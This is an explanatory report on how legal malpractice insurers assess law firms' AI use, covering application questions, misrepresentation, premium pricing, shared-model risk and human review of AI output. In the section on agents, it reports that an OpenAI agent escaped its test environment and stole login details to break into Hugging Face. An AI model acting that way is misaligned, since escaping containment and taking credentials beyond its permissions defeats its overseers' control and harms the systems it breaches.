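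The same form has 20 lettered questions about conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property. Firms must estimate how many leases with rising ground rents they have handled since 2007 and explain how they decide whether a building falls under the Building Safety Act. Insurers presumably learned from past claims what to ask about leases and unsafe buildings, but they have little claims experience with AI.

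Other forms seem to have no AI question at all:

- Miller's *Solicitors PII Proposal Form* (form P590, undated) comes from another broker. It does ask about any change in the business model that might affect the firm's risk, which could include a switch to agents.
- CNA's *Application for Lawyers Professional Liability Insurance* (form LCP2) is American. The copy online is undated and may be an old edition.
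- Lexon's *Professional Indemnity Insurance Renewing & New Practice Questionnaire 2026/27* (2026) is for Queensland's compulsory scheme and dates from February 2026. It mainly collects fee income, staff numbers and areas of practice.

This is a small sample, and only one of the four forms is American. Insurers may also ask about AI in unpublished supplements.

### How much insurers ask in practice

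Burke, the Jencap broker, told IA Magazine in April 2026 that underwriters ask firms at renewal how they use AI, but that this "remains largely a check-the-box inquiry". Garczynski of EPIC told Snape that many underwriters ask supplementary questions about AI, although the wording of applications has not caught up. According to Gallagher's *AI in the Practice*, insurers are beginning to ask how firms govern AI and increasingly treat the lack of an AI policy as a risk factor.

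Some English firms have faced longer lists of questions. One firm owner told the Law Gazette in 2026, "I couldn't believe the number of questions" about AI on the renewal form. The insurer asked about policies, risk plans and how staff were using AI. In the same article, Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton said insurers were still fact-finding and mainly wanted to know whether a firm had a risk policy, without going into its details. Both accounts could be true, because insurers can ask questions that aren't on a broker's standard form.

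An insurer learns fairly little from a yes to Marsh's question, because a firm can tick the box even if its lawyers have never read its AI policy. 8am's survey suggests that few firms enforce an AI policy.

### Older questions that already reach AI

Insurers can also learn about AI problems from questions they wrote for other purposes. CNA asks whether any lawyer at the firm has ever been disbarred, suspended, reprimanded or "sanctioned in any other way". If a judge has fined one of the firm's lawyers over a made-up citation, yes is the safer answer, although the firm could argue that the question covers only professional discipline. Marsh, Miller and CNA all ask about known mistakes that might lead to a claim. If the invented firm has discovered that its AI tool left a clause out of a contract, it has to report the mistake even though the question doesn't mention AI.

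Marsh also asks whether the firm requires one person to set up each payment from the client account and another to verify it. If an agent makes payments alone, the firm has to answer no. This is probably the closest any of these forms comes to a question about what an agent may do.

The answers to other old questions could also mislead an insurer. CNA asks whether a firm has more than three support staff for each lawyer, presumably because lawyers can supervise only so many people. If the invented firm replaced ten paralegals with agents, its ratio would look better, even though its lawyers might have more work to check. CNA also asks whether the firm keeps two independent systems for tracking court deadlines. If the same agent entered dates in both systems, it could enter the same misread date in each.

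### What insurers' advisers think they should ask

In February 2026, the law firm Browne Jacobson published a longer list, *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. Two months later, *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) suggested questions to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association. Both lists are advice to insurers, not application forms in use.

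| Subject | Browne Jacobson | Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Where the firm uses AI | Which activities it helps with, and how far the firm has built it into them | None |
| Tools and data | How the firm vetted the vendor, and how it uses and stores customer data | Whether the system is open or ring-fenced |
| Checking | Whether people review all legal output before it goes to courts or clients | Who checks the output, and their qualifications |
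| Client consent | Whether clients approve the use of AI, and how the firm tells them about it | Whether clients consent to the use of their confidential data |
| Staff training | None | What training users receive |
| Vendor contracts | What liability the supplier accepts | How the contract divides the risk and limits liability |
| Past AI incidents | None | None |

Insurers ask where a firm uses AI so they can distinguish routine administration from higher-risk work, such as support for legal advice. The hypothetical firm would have to say that it uses AI to review and draft supply contracts, which puts it in the higher-risk group.

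Browne Jacobson's question about checking covers only output that goes to "courts or clients", but the firm's agent emails the other side of a negotiation without review. The firm could truthfully say that lawyers review everything sent to courts and clients, and the insurer would miss the riskiest thing the agent does. An insurer could fix this by asking whether lawyers review everything that leaves the firm.

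Asking about vendor contracts could reveal a gap in the policy's cover. Browne Jacobson warns that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude cover where the policyholder has signed away the insurer's right to recover money from someone else. AI vendors usually cap their liability, so a firm could trigger the exclusion just by accepting their standard terms. Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers who don't intend this result may need to add an endorsement.

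Surprisingly, neither list includes a question about past AI incidents. The general questions about claims and known mistakes would cover some of them, but not an invented citation that a partner spotted before filing. Such near misses would be useful to insurers because they have so few AI claims to learn from.

### Questions about agents

In August 2026, Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* proposed questions about agents for cyber insurers. An OpenAI agent had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while testing its own hacking abilities. It escaped from its test environment and stole login details because that was the most efficient way to reach its goal. CyberCube, a company that analyses cyber risk, has listed similar topics that insurers are watching, according to Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. If a malpractice insurer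 put these questions to the invented firm, the answers might look like this:

- Who is accountable for the agent? Browne Jacobson wants a named person for each system. The firm names the partner who runs its contracts practice, but she has never read the agent's instructions.
- What can the agent reach? CyberCube suggests checking whether an agent has only the access it needs. The firm's agent can open every client's folder, although it works for one client at a time.
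- What needs approval? CyberCube's examples of high-impact actions are deleting data and changing systems. For a law firm, they would include emailing the other side, filing a document and moving client money. With the approval setting off, the agent sends emails without asking.
- What must the agent never do? Browne Jacobson asks for written prohibitions. The firm wrote its AI policy for chatbots, and the policy doesn't mention agents.
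- Can the firm see what the agent did? The software keeps a log but deletes entries after 90 days. A client might not complain for three years.

An underwriter would learn far more from these answers than from a tick beside question 11(h). But a cyber insurer mostly worries that an agent will access things it shouldn't or damage a system, while a malpractice insurer also has to worry about an agent that stays within its permissions and gets the law wrong. For example, an agent with access to a single contract can still leave out the clause on late deliveries. A malpractice insurer would therefore also need to ask what legal work the agent does, and whether a lawyer with the right expertise reads that work before anyone relies on it.

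Even cyber insurance forms don't necessarily include questions about AI. The *SafeLaw™ Cyber Wrap Insurance Application*, an undated form for law firms, covers security patches, backups and multi-factor authentication, but seems to have no question about AI or agents. It includes a warning that the insurer may scan applicants' internet-facing systems for weaknesses. A scan might find an outdated server, but probably wouldn't show whether the firm had switched off an agent's approval setting.

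### What an untrue answer costs

An untrue answer usually matters only if it is material. Under the SafeLaw application, a fact is material if knowing it would "naturally and reasonably influence" an insurer's decision to offer cover, its estimate of the risk or the premium it charges. Marsh gives a similar test for English law, based on the judgment of a "prudent insurer".

Suppose the invented firm's insurer asks whether a lawyer approves everything the agent sends. A partner answers yes without checking, although the approval setting is off, and an unreviewed email later costs a client $600,000. The insurer could refuse to pay that claim or try to rescind the whole policy. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that an inaccurate or incomplete answer about AI could lead to either. Rescission is usually much worse because it also removes cover for claims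 that have nothing to do with AI. If the insurer rescinded the policy and another client claimed $1 million that year over a deadline that a lawyer missed, the firm would have to pay $1.6 million plus the cost of defending both claims, though it would normally get its premium back.

The insurer would have to show that the answer mattered, which could be difficult if it offers every firm the same terms whatever the firm answers. The false answer about unreviewed emails is more likely to be material than a wrong date for the firm's last AI training session. Some state laws and policies also protect a firm unless its false statement contributed to the loss or was material to the risk behind the particular claim, according to Haynes Boone's *5 issues for policyholders pursuing recovery litigation to consider*. Under such a rule, the false answer about emails should not affect the claim over the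 missed deadline.

An answer can also become untrue after the firm gives it. CNA requires firms to report material changes between signing the application and the start of the policy. If the firm turned off the approval setting the day before the policy began, it would probably have to tell CNA, but that clause would not apply to the same change a month later, and CNA might not find out until renewal. Law360 recommends that firms tie their AI answers to a specific date, so that an insurer can't use later changes to call the answers misleading.

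Firms should also be careful about promising too much. "Our policy requires a lawyer to approve every email" is easier to defend than "A lawyer approves every email", which becomes untrue the first time someone forgets. But the firm must actually have that policy, and must not use the answer to hide that everyone ignores it. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a July 2026 checklist for British brokers, includes the question of whether the controls that insurers expect are "implicit conditions of cover". The question appears under crime and fraud, but a law firm could usefully ask its malpractice insurer the same thing. If lawyer approval were a condition, the firm could lose cover for a claim because of one lapse, even though its application was honest.

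In England, a firm can also get into trouble for omitting material information. Marsh and Miller both tell firms to disclose it even if no question covers it. Miller's form has no AI question, so an English firm with an unreviewed agent should probably mention the agent there anyway. American firms generally have less duty to volunteer information, although CNA's applicants must declare that they have not suppressed any material facts.

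English insurers can't rescind the compulsory cover, so the firm's main risk is losing cover above it. According to Marsh, an insurer that would have charged more had it known the truth can reduce its payment in proportion. Suppose an excess insurer charged £8,000 but would have charged £10,000 for a firm with an unreviewed agent. It would then pay only 80% of a £2 million claim, leaving the firm £400,000 short. The insurer could cancel the policy and return the premium if it would have refused the firm, or cancel and keep the premium if the firm misled it deliberately or recklessly.

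Maher of Keystone Law told Shahid that insurers may examine claims more closely when low premiums thin their margins, and advised firms to read the declarations they sign.

### AI that the firm does not know about

A partner can unknowingly give an insurer wrong answers about AI, because lawyers and staff use tools that the firm never chose. USI Affinity's *Managing AI Risks with Law Firm Guidelines*, by a broker's malpractice insurance team, describes AI use at many firms as informal and inconsistent. The Law Gazette reports that 14% of delegates polled in one session at a Law Society conference on risk and compliance agreed that AI was "allowed but largely unmanaged". In another session, almost half said individual fee-earners were responsible for managing AI use, while 24% named the supervising or managing partner. If each lawyer manages her own AI use, nobody at the firm may know enough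 to complete the insurer's form. The problem is probably worse at firms that don't send people to compliance conferences.

Some lawyers use AI without knowing it. In *We Cannot Avoid AI* (2025), the insurer CNA tells lawyers that this may happen when they type an email in Outlook. A firm that writes "we do not use AI" is therefore probably wrong, though CNA would seem inconsistent if it called that answer dishonest. The right answer also depends heavily on how the insurer defines AI. Law360 describes a form, not written for lawyers, in which the insurer Philadelphia Indemnity asks whether a business uses "Generative AI in producing original content" but doesn't properly define the term. A firm could reasonably read that as including a suggested sentence in an email, or as covering only whole documents.

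Eloise Butterworth of the consultancy HiveRisk told the Law Gazette that insurers will probably worry more about firms that say they have banned AI or don't use it, because their staff may be using it without any guardrails. A ban that works would reassure an insurer, so the insurer would want to know how the firm checks that staff aren't using AI.

Whether an honest mistake counts against a firm depends partly on the wording of the declaration it signs. Suppose a partner writes that the firm uses only two approved tools, not knowing that an associate drafts contracts with ChatGPT. SafeLaw applicants declare that their answers are true "to the best of their knowledge and belief, after reasonable inquiry". The partner would probably be safe under that wording if she had asked her colleagues. Applicants to CNA declare, after inquiry, that the information is "true, accurate and complete", with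 no exception for things they didn't know. If CNA asked about AI under the same declaration, it could argue that the answer was false even if the partner had checked carefully. The insurer would still have to show that the associate's use was material.

English firms are responsible for what they ought to know as well as what they know. Under the test in Marsh's form, that includes anything a reasonable search would have revealed. The form asks the firm to name the people whose knowledge counts and describe how it searched, for example by consulting department heads. A search limited to the IT department's list of licences would miss AI use on an associate's phone.

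Law360 recommends agreeing a definition of AI with the insurer, consulting every part of the business, and saying so when a supplier won't disclose its own AI use. The invented firm could attach a page to its application that says:

> As of 4 January 2027, the firm has approved two AI research tools and one agent, which sends some emails without a lawyer's approval. In December we asked all lawyers and staff which other AI tools they use for work, and we list their answers below. Other software we use may include AI features that we do not know about.

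An underwriter may well ask more questions, especially about the second sentence. But the firm would answer them before a claim, when it can still turn the approval setting back on.

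## Does AI use change what a law firm pays for cover?

AI use doesn't yet seem to change what most law firms pay for malpractice insurance. No insurer appears to have published a discount or surcharge for it, and competition has kept prices roughly flat in the United States and pushed them down in England. American insurers still base the premium mainly on how many lawyers a firm has. That method will work less well if AI agents let 10 lawyers do the work of 20.

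### How an insurer builds a premium

Nearly all malpractice insurers set a firm's premium by multiplying its number of lawyers by a rate per lawyer and then adjusting the result, according to *Why Professional Liability Premiums Change*, a 2015 article by the North Carolina insurer Lawyers Mutual.

The rate starts from the average loss per lawyer, which actuaries call the pure premium. Zureich, the insurer's president, explains in a follow-up article that this is the number of claims per lawyer multiplied by the average cost of a claim, including defence. If 100 lawyers produce four claims a year and each claim costs $60,000, the pure premium is $2,400 per lawyer. The insurer then adds its expenses and allows for the interest it will earn before it pays the claims.

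Several things move the price up or down from there:

- Practice area. Criminal defence produces few claims and small ones. Commercial property work also produces few, but they are expensive enough that its lawyers pay more than residential property lawyers, who face many small claims.
- Limit. Lawyers Mutual starts from a limit of $100,000 per claim and applies a factor for anything higher. Doubling the limit doesn't double the premium, because few claims are large enough to use the extra cover.
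- Retention. The more of each claim the firm pays itself, the less the insurer charges.
- Past work. A lawyer's first claims-made policy is cheap, since few mistakes lead to a claim within the year. At Lawyers Mutual the price then climbs over six years. Embroker's *Insuring Your Law Firm* puts the biggest jump between the first year and the second.
- Place and claims history. The history takes some interpretation. LAWPRO (2026) would worry less about a lawyer who reported ten harmless matters in 40 years than about a third-year lawyer who has reported nothing and files applications late.

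Suppose the insurer of the invented 20-lawyer firm starts at $4,000 per lawyer, or $80,000 in total. It multiplies that by 1.5 because the firm does commercial work, which gives $120,000. The other factors leave the figure unchanged. The underwriter can then apply a credit or debit for things the formula leaves out, such as how well the partners supervise junior lawyers. If the insurer's rules allow 25% either way, the firm pays between $90,000 and $150,000.

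An underwriter who disliked the firm's AI agent could raise the premium in that last step, and the firm might never know, because it would see only the total. Comparing quotes wouldn't help much. In Arizona Attorney's *Premiums and Trends* (2006), three insurers priced the same lawyer at $9,288, $2,916 and $3,218. Those quotes are 20 years old, but differences that large could hide almost any adjustment for AI.

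### When agents replace lawyers

Suppose the firm handles 1,000 matters a year. It buys more agents, ten lawyers leave, and the remaining ten handle the same 1,000 matters. The premium falls from $120,000 to $60,000, or from $120 per matter to $60.

If the insurer expected to spend $72,000 of the old premium on claims, and the number and cost of claims per matter stay the same, it loses $12,000 before paying its expenses. Even with the full 25% debit, it would collect only $75,000. The new premium is right only if agents halve the cost of claims per matter. They might, if they are good at catching missed deadlines and forgotten clauses, but no insurer has published data that could show whether they do.

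The insurer also collects less premium as soon as the ten lawyers leave, even though the firm's claims-made policy normally still covers their old work.

Insurers would eventually notice that with half as many lawyers doing the same work, claims per lawyer double, even if agents make no more mistakes than people did. The pure premium per lawyer doubles too. If every firm had halved its staff, the insurer could charge $8,000 per lawyer and collect what it used to. But firms will adopt agents at different speeds. If the insurer raised the rate for everyone, a firm that still has 20 lawyers and no agents would pay more, although its risk hasn't changed. Such firms would have good reason to switch insurers, and as they left, undercharged firms would make up more of the insurer's business.

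### What could replace headcount

English insurers already price mainly on fee income. Brokers call the premium as a share of that income the "rate". The SRA's research found that firms typically pay 3% to 9% of turnover, with property work at 8% to 12% and divorce at 2% to 7%.

Fee income is a better basis for premiums than the number of lawyers when a firm uses agents, provided the firm's fees don't fall. If the invented firm bills $10 million and pays 1.2% of it, the premium is $120,000 however many lawyers it employs. If agents make the work cheaper and the firm cuts its bills to $6 million, the premium falls to $72,000 for the same 1,000 matters. In England, the SRA's research found that firms with more fee earners for each pound of turnover tend to pay a higher rate, so a firm that replaced solicitors with software might pay a lower one. But the data probably come from before firms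 had agents, and insurers may treat these firms differently from others with few fee earners for their turnover.

Charging by the matter follows the volume of work more closely. Besides the C$100 levy on lawsuits, Ontario's lawyers pay C$65 for each property transaction. LAWPRO explains in a slide for lawyers that "a greater volume of work means a greater claims risk". A lawyer who closes 300 property deals a year pays C$19,500 in levies, six times the 2026 base premium. If an agent let her close 600, she would pay C$39,000, whether or not LAWPRO knew she used one.

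The Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador has a similar levy. For 2026 it raised the charge for a civil proceeding from C$70 to C$85, but cut the property levy from C$30 to C$25 and the base premium from C$1,100 to C$900, so the changes look like ordinary actuarial adjustments by practice area with no obvious connection to AI.

A levy works well for lawsuits and house sales because they are easy to count, but advice on supply contracts is harder to count. A firm could record five contracts for one client as a single matter, and a $20,000 contract would cost as much to insure as a $20 million one. An insurer of commercial firms would probably do better to use both fee income, to measure the size of the work, and the number of matters, to check whether fees have fallen faster than risk.

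### What has happened to prices

American sources differ on whether rates are rising. Most insurers in the EPIC survey planned to raise rates in 2026. Garczynski attributes this mainly to defence costs, though she also names AI among the things making claims larger. But Brown & Brown reports that rates per lawyer have stayed largely flat, with some firms paying slightly more and others slightly less. Large firms have had a harder time, particularly where insurers in Bermuda want higher premiums for the highest layers of cover. Both accounts can be right, because EPIC asked insurers of large firms what they planned, while Brown & Brown describes what firms of all sizes paid. Competition can easily prevent a planned increase, and Garczynski told Snape that capacity was abundant.

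AM Best comes closest to linking AI with price. It lists "AI-related exposures" among several causes of a harder pricing environment since 2020, along with defence costs, inflation and a growing number of claims above $1 million. It doesn't say how much each contributed, and few lawyers used generative AI in the first half of that period. *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Continue Growth Amid Emerging Risks* reports that direct premiums at the 16 specialist insurers it covers grew more than 18% from 2020 to 2025, after growing less than 1% in the previous five years. AM Best expects growth of 1% to 2% for the rest of 2026.

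Those insurers had a combined ratio of 107 in 2025, meaning that claims and expenses were about $107 for every $100 of premium. That would normally push prices up, but investment income has helped their overall results. Their surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, doubled in ten years to about $2.4 billion, so they can afford to compete on price for some time, even if AI claims are starting to arrive.

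In England, the price of cover fell while AI use spread. Lockton's *Portfolio Analysis* (2026) covers about 1,600 firms that renewed between June 2025 and May 2026. Their fee income rose by an average of 8.97%, while the cost of the first layer of cover fell by an average of 11% as a share of that income, according to Legal Futures' *Law firms saving on PII as “favourable” market continues*. A firm with £5 million in fees and a rate of 5% that matched both averages would have paid £250,000 one year and about £242,000 the next. If insurers were charging extra for AI, competition more than offset it.

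### Discounts, surcharges and predictions

The discounts that insurers publish are for things other than AI. LAWPRO's *Your 2026 Program* (2025) lists no AI discount. General Star, which insures American firms of up to ten lawyers, cuts the retention by 10% for each year without a claim, up to 50%. American insurers generally file their rating rules with state regulators, so there could be an AI factor in a filing that nobody has reported on.

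AI can still affect the price through a firm's claims record. If an agent's mistake leads to a claim, a General Star client stops earning the lower retention, just as it would after a paralegal's mistake. If AI reduces claims, the price should likewise fall. LAWPRO says an insurer has an obligation to adjust when better technology or controls reduce what it pays, but it would need to see the reduction first.

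Burke, the Jencap broker, expects more direct consequences. In April 2026 he told IA Magazine that firms without documented AI protocols would fall out of "preferred-risk tiers", the groups that get the best terms, within 12 to 18 months. That would be between April and October 2027, so it is too early to say whether he is right. If losing preferred status meant losing a 25% credit, the invented firm's premium would rise by a third, from $90,000 to $120,000.

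There is some reason to doubt this prediction. Underwriters' AI questions are still a box to tick, and insurers can't sort firms by documents they haven't asked to see. The market also has so much capacity that a firm downgraded by one insurer can try another. Still, others in the market expect something similar. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, report that the Lloyd's Market Association thinks pricing may come to reflect how well each firm governs AI, rather than the sector averages insurers use now. Lockton expects English insurers to become more selective and to reward firms that can show good governance.

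Lockton has gone a little further on agents, warning in November 2026 that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Different terms would make sense for the invented firm, whose agent sends emails without approval, but Lockton's warning is only about a possible change.

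### Why insurers struggle to price AI

Actuaries price malpractice insurance from past claims. At Lawyers Mutual, they look back five, seven or ten years, estimate the final cost of open claims, and assume that trends will continue. Lawyers' use of generative AI grew so recently that even the five-year period includes years before that growth.

A single state also produces few claims to learn from. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance counted 102 legal malpractice claims that closed in 2023. If AI played a part in 5% of them, or about five a year, chance alone would move the count between two and nine in most years. An insurer that saw the count rise from three to seven couldn't tell whether AI had become more dangerous. Dividing the claims by practice area, or separating agents from chatbots, would leave counts of one or zero. National insurers have more data, but they would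 have to start recording whether AI was involved.

A vendor can also replace the model behind a firm's agent several times during a policy, while the insurer sets the premium only once. Longer policies make this worse, and Shahid reports that 44% of the English firms in broker Howden's figures chose terms of more than 12 months in April 2026, up from 9% in 2023. A new model may well make the agent better, in which case the firm has overpaid. But Carmichael (2026), in *What does autonomous AI change for insurance*, points out that autonomous AI is harder to predict than software that follows fixed instructions, so an insurer can't assume that good results from one version will carry over to the next. The Edinburgh Futures Institute recommends monitoring AI systems continuously and grouping them by how much they do without approval and how often their parts change. A malpractice insurer that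 talks to the firm once a year currently has no practical way to do this.

Lawyers may also struggle to explain why an AI system did what it did. Chubb expects this to raise legal costs when a claim depends on proving negligence or a defect. Since defence costs are already the insurers' main complaint, AI could make claims more expensive without making them more frequent.

### When many firms use the same model

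Insurers usually manage uncertainty by covering many firms, because firms rarely have bad years at the same time. A widely used AI model weakens that protection, because one flaw can affect many firms at once. A report described in Carrier Management (2026) warns that this can happen even if each organisation manages its own risk well. LAWPRO sees a smaller version of the problem at specialist firms that rely on shared precedents, where one faulty document can harm many clients.

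An invented insurer shows how expensive this could be. It covers 1,000 law firms, each AI claim costs it $500,000, and it expects ten such claims in an average year, for a total of $5 million. It wants enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200. How much it needs depends on how the claims are connected:

- Separate errors. Each firm has a 1% chance of a claim, and one firm's mistake has nothing to do with another's.
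- A partly shared model. Each firm has a 0.8% chance of its own unrelated claim. In addition, 200 of the firms use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that produces a claim against all 200.
- A fully shared model. All 1,000 firms use the same model, with a 1% yearly chance of a fault that produces a claim against every one of them.

The last column assumes that investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital the insurer holds above its average loss. It leaves out the insurer's expenses.

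| | Average yearly loss | Money needed for a very bad year | Capital above the average | Price per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | $5 million | $9.5 million | $4.5 million | $5,450 |
| Partly shared model | $5 million | $104 million | $99 million | $14,900 |
| Fully shared model | $5 million | $500 million | $495 million | $54,500 |

The average loss is $5,000 per firm in all three cases, but the price rises tenfold. An actuary who had ten years of claims data but didn't know about the shared model would probably see about ten claims a year or fewer, and would set the price far too low.

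Real losses should be less extreme than in the last row. Firms use different AI models, lawyers catch some of the errors, and clients would discover the rest over several years, which would spread the claims across several years' policies. The insurer could buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but a reinsurer that covers many malpractice insurers would be exposed to the same faulty model through all of them. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect insurers to start modelling this risk and to tighten the clauses that combine related claims. Those clauses would help the insurer less here than when all the claims come from one firm, because each of the 200 firms has its own policy with its own limit.

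Insurers in England sometimes split the cover for a single firm between them. This co-insurance grew from 7% of the firms in Lockton's figures in 2023/24 to 23% in 2025/26. It limits an insurer's loss when one firm has several very large claims, but not when a fault in an AI model affects many firms that use it. If the same fault hits every firm, an insurer with half of the risk at 2,000 firms loses as much as one with all of the risk at 1,000. To limit that loss, the insurer would have to know which model each firm's software runs on, and products from different vendors can run on the same one.

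## What safeguards do insurers ask for, and do they prevent errors?

Malpractice insurers tell law firms to have a lawyer check everything AI produces, but no publicly available policy seems to make that check a condition of cover. Nobody seems to have measured how often practising lawyers catch AI errors. The nearest evidence suggests that reviewers miss many errors when they are short of time. Some errors, such as a missing clause, are hard to find just by reading the finished document.

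### Advice, underwriting and conditions

By April 2023, about two months before a judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the insurer ALAS had sent its member firms a bulletin titled "ChatGPT—Not Ready for Prime Time". It covered hallucinations, data privacy and the possible need to disclose AI use, according to eDiscovery Today's *Insurer Sent Law Firms a ChatGPT Warning* (2023). Mary Beth Robinson, then head of loss prevention at ALAS, said the insurer was not taking a "no, never" approach but worried that firms could get carried away. Nesheba Kittling, who later held the same title, recommends private, closed AI tools, according to ALAS's *Nesheba Kittling Quoted in Law.com Article Regarding PE Law Firm Ownership*.

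Most of what insurers publish is still advice, and a firm doesn't lose its cover just for ignoring it. CNA's *Building a Safe and Practical Law Firm Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) tells firms to verify all AI content before sharing it with clients, courts or opposing parties, though a disclaimer says the author's opinions are not necessarily CNA's. The OSB Professional Liability Fund, Oregon's compulsory insurer, leaves decisions about implementation "to your discretion" in its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) and disclaims any intention to set the standard of care. A client's lawyer might still use such guidance in a malpractice case to argue that careful firms check AI output.

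Safeguards can also influence underwriters. Zaroski, of the broker Gallagher, reported in August 2023 that underwriters were already asking firms how they controlled the risks of AI. According to *Artificial intelligence claims against law firms* (2025), by the broker WTW, underwriters generally favour firms with a considered, risk-aware approach. Gallagher's *The Efficiency Tool That Became a Liability* describes firms with defined policies, training and controls as having "a more stable and insurable profile". Neither broker quantifies the advantage, and both have an interest in selling advice on how to get it.

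A binding condition would put much more pressure on a firm, because the firm could lose its cover for a claim if it breached the condition. The Attorneys Advantage form already has one, which requires a phone check of payment instructions. Under a similar condition for agents, an insurer might cover the consequences of an agent's email only if a lawyer had approved it. There seems to be no public example of a lawyers' policy with such a term, or of a law firm's version of the AI warranties that Willis has reported. In England, the minimum terms prohibit such a condition in compulsory cover.

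Some people in the trade describe cover as if it already depended on human review. Burke, the Jencap broker, told IA Magazine that policies will provide cover "where human oversight, review and protocols are in place". Gallagher says AI errors may be covered "if appropriate supervision standards are met". They may be thinking of the weak argument that unchecked work is not a professional service. An insurer that wants to refuse claims over unreviewed work should write that condition into its policy, where firms can see it and compare it with a competitor's.

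### What each safeguard can prevent

The most concrete safeguard is to check every citation at its source. A lawyer looks up each case in a legal database to confirm that it exists, then reads it to see whether it supports the argument. Software can help with both steps. ABA Journal describes Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word and flags possible hallucinations, and Benchly, which also looks for cases that don't fit the context. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund advises firms not to use general-purpose AI tools to generate citations. A brief can still omit the leading case even if it passes all these checks.

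Lists of approved tools keep staff from using software the firm hasn't vetted. But approval is often about security, and a secure tool can still get the law wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) notes that the New York courts' technology division approves AI products as technically safe without deciding whether they suit a particular task. The invented firm could make its list more useful by approving tasks as well as tools. For instance, it might let its agent compare supply contracts with a client's standard terms, but not advise on which country's law should govern them. Insurers can also steer firms towards particular products. Lawyers Mutual in North Carolina has arranged a discount for its policyholders on Querious, an AI platform for lawyers. The discount applies to the software subscription, not the insurance premium.

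Closed systems protect client secrets. LAWPRO tells Ontario's lawyers to use paid versions of AI tools and shows them the shield with a green tick that marks the secure business version of Microsoft Copilot. CNA says a firm's internal barriers between clients must also apply inside its AI systems. The invented firm's agent would not meet that requirement, because it can open every client's folder. Restricting its access would make a leak less likely but wouldn't make the agent better at drafting contracts.

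Client consent mainly prevents disputes. Burke calls client sign-off "a great protection against a future claim". A client who agreed to let the firm put the client's price list into a named tool can hardly complain about it later. But agreeing to the use of AI doesn't mean agreeing to careless work, so the client could still sue over a missing clause.

Training should help lawyers who don't know that AI can invent cases. But it didn't prevent the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's Prince Global motion, even though the firm already required its lawyers to take it. Lawyers may learn more from a bad experience. In a survey of 380 law students in India, those who said they had come across fabricated citations also reported checking AI output more often, according to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). This could also be because students who check more find more fabrications.

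A course on AI also can't teach a lawyer an unfamiliar area of law. LAWPRO warns of "Dabbler danger!!!" in a slide about using AI to draft a lease. A commercial litigator could get a convincing lease from a chatbot in a minute without knowing which clauses a property lawyer would expect in it.

Records can limit the damage from an error, though they don't prevent the first one. CNA recommends keeping logs of prompts and outputs, plus a plan for dealing with hallucinations that includes correcting the document, telling the court if its rules require it, and finding the cause. If the invented firm found a bad clause in one contract, it could use the log to find other contracts the agent drafted the same way. A log could also hurt the firm in a malpractice case, since the client's lawyer would cite any entries showing that one of the firm's lawyers approved 60 emails in ten minutes.

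Insurers have given less attention to limits on what an agent may send or file, but their general rules on review already cover the subject. CNA's advice to verify AI content before an opposing party sees it would rule out the unreviewed emails. Stell's *Why Your Law Firm Needs an AI Use Policy Now* also tells Lawyers Mutual's policyholders to have a qualified attorney review all AI output, including emails. The firm would do better to enforce the rule through the software, by not giving the agent permission to send email, because a busy lawyer can forget a written policy.

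### How often is legal AI wrong?

Reported error rates for legal AI vary widely. Williams cites tests in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions wrongly, while commercial research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33%. Bar associations were already citing both sets of tests in 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

The more recent *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that leading models handled established principles of Indian contract law and older cases well, but struggled with Parliament's 2018 changes to the Specific Relief Act, which governs remedies such as ordering a party to perform a contract. The highest rate of confident wrong answers was 31.7%, though models probably see less Indian law than American law in training. A confident answer based on a repealed rule is hard for a reviewer to spot because nothing in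 its tone suggests a problem.

The invented firm could measure its agent's error rate by running the agent on 200 old contracts that its lawyers have already checked thoroughly. If the agent made a mistake in four of them, the measured rate would be 2%. With so few errors, the true rate could easily be from about 0.5% to 5%. The firm would also have to repeat the test after the vendor changed the model. Williams notes that performance can shift even when the model's name stays the same.

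### How often do lawyers catch the errors?

Suppose a firm handles 1,000 contracts a year, the agent makes an error in 2% of them, and the reviewing lawyers catch 80% of those errors. Of the 20 contracts with errors, the lawyers would correct 16 and miss four, though most of those four may never cost a client anything.

The 80% is invented, and lawyers have no good figure to replace it. Williams explains that existing studies of legal AI count how often tools fail but don't measure how likely someone is to notice the failure. Researchers have measured this for decades in aircraft cockpits, control rooms and clinics. A law firm could measure it by planting known errors in some of the agent's drafts and counting how many its lawyers find.

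Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, could mean that lawyers catch a smaller share of errors as the technology improves. Desai's term for much the same thing is "cognitive surrender". Suppose a new model halves the agent's error rate to 1%. If the lawyers still catch 80% of errors, 2 documents in 1,000 go out wrong. If they check less carefully and catch 60%, the firm is back to 4 in 1,000, and at 50% the number rises to 5. Desai told Intelligent Insurer that even a small error rate can lead to poor decisions and claims.

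Reviewers also find some errors much more easily than others. Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a document, such as a false quotation, from omissions, such as a missing authority or fact. A lawyer can check a quotation against its source, but she can't see from the document what the AI left out, so Williams concludes that she can find an omission only by redoing the work. That conclusion seems too strong for routine documents. If the client's standard terms include a clause on late deliveries, a lawyer with a checklist can see in seconds that the contract lacks one. The conclusion is much closer to the truth for legal research, where nobody has a list of the cases the AI should have found.

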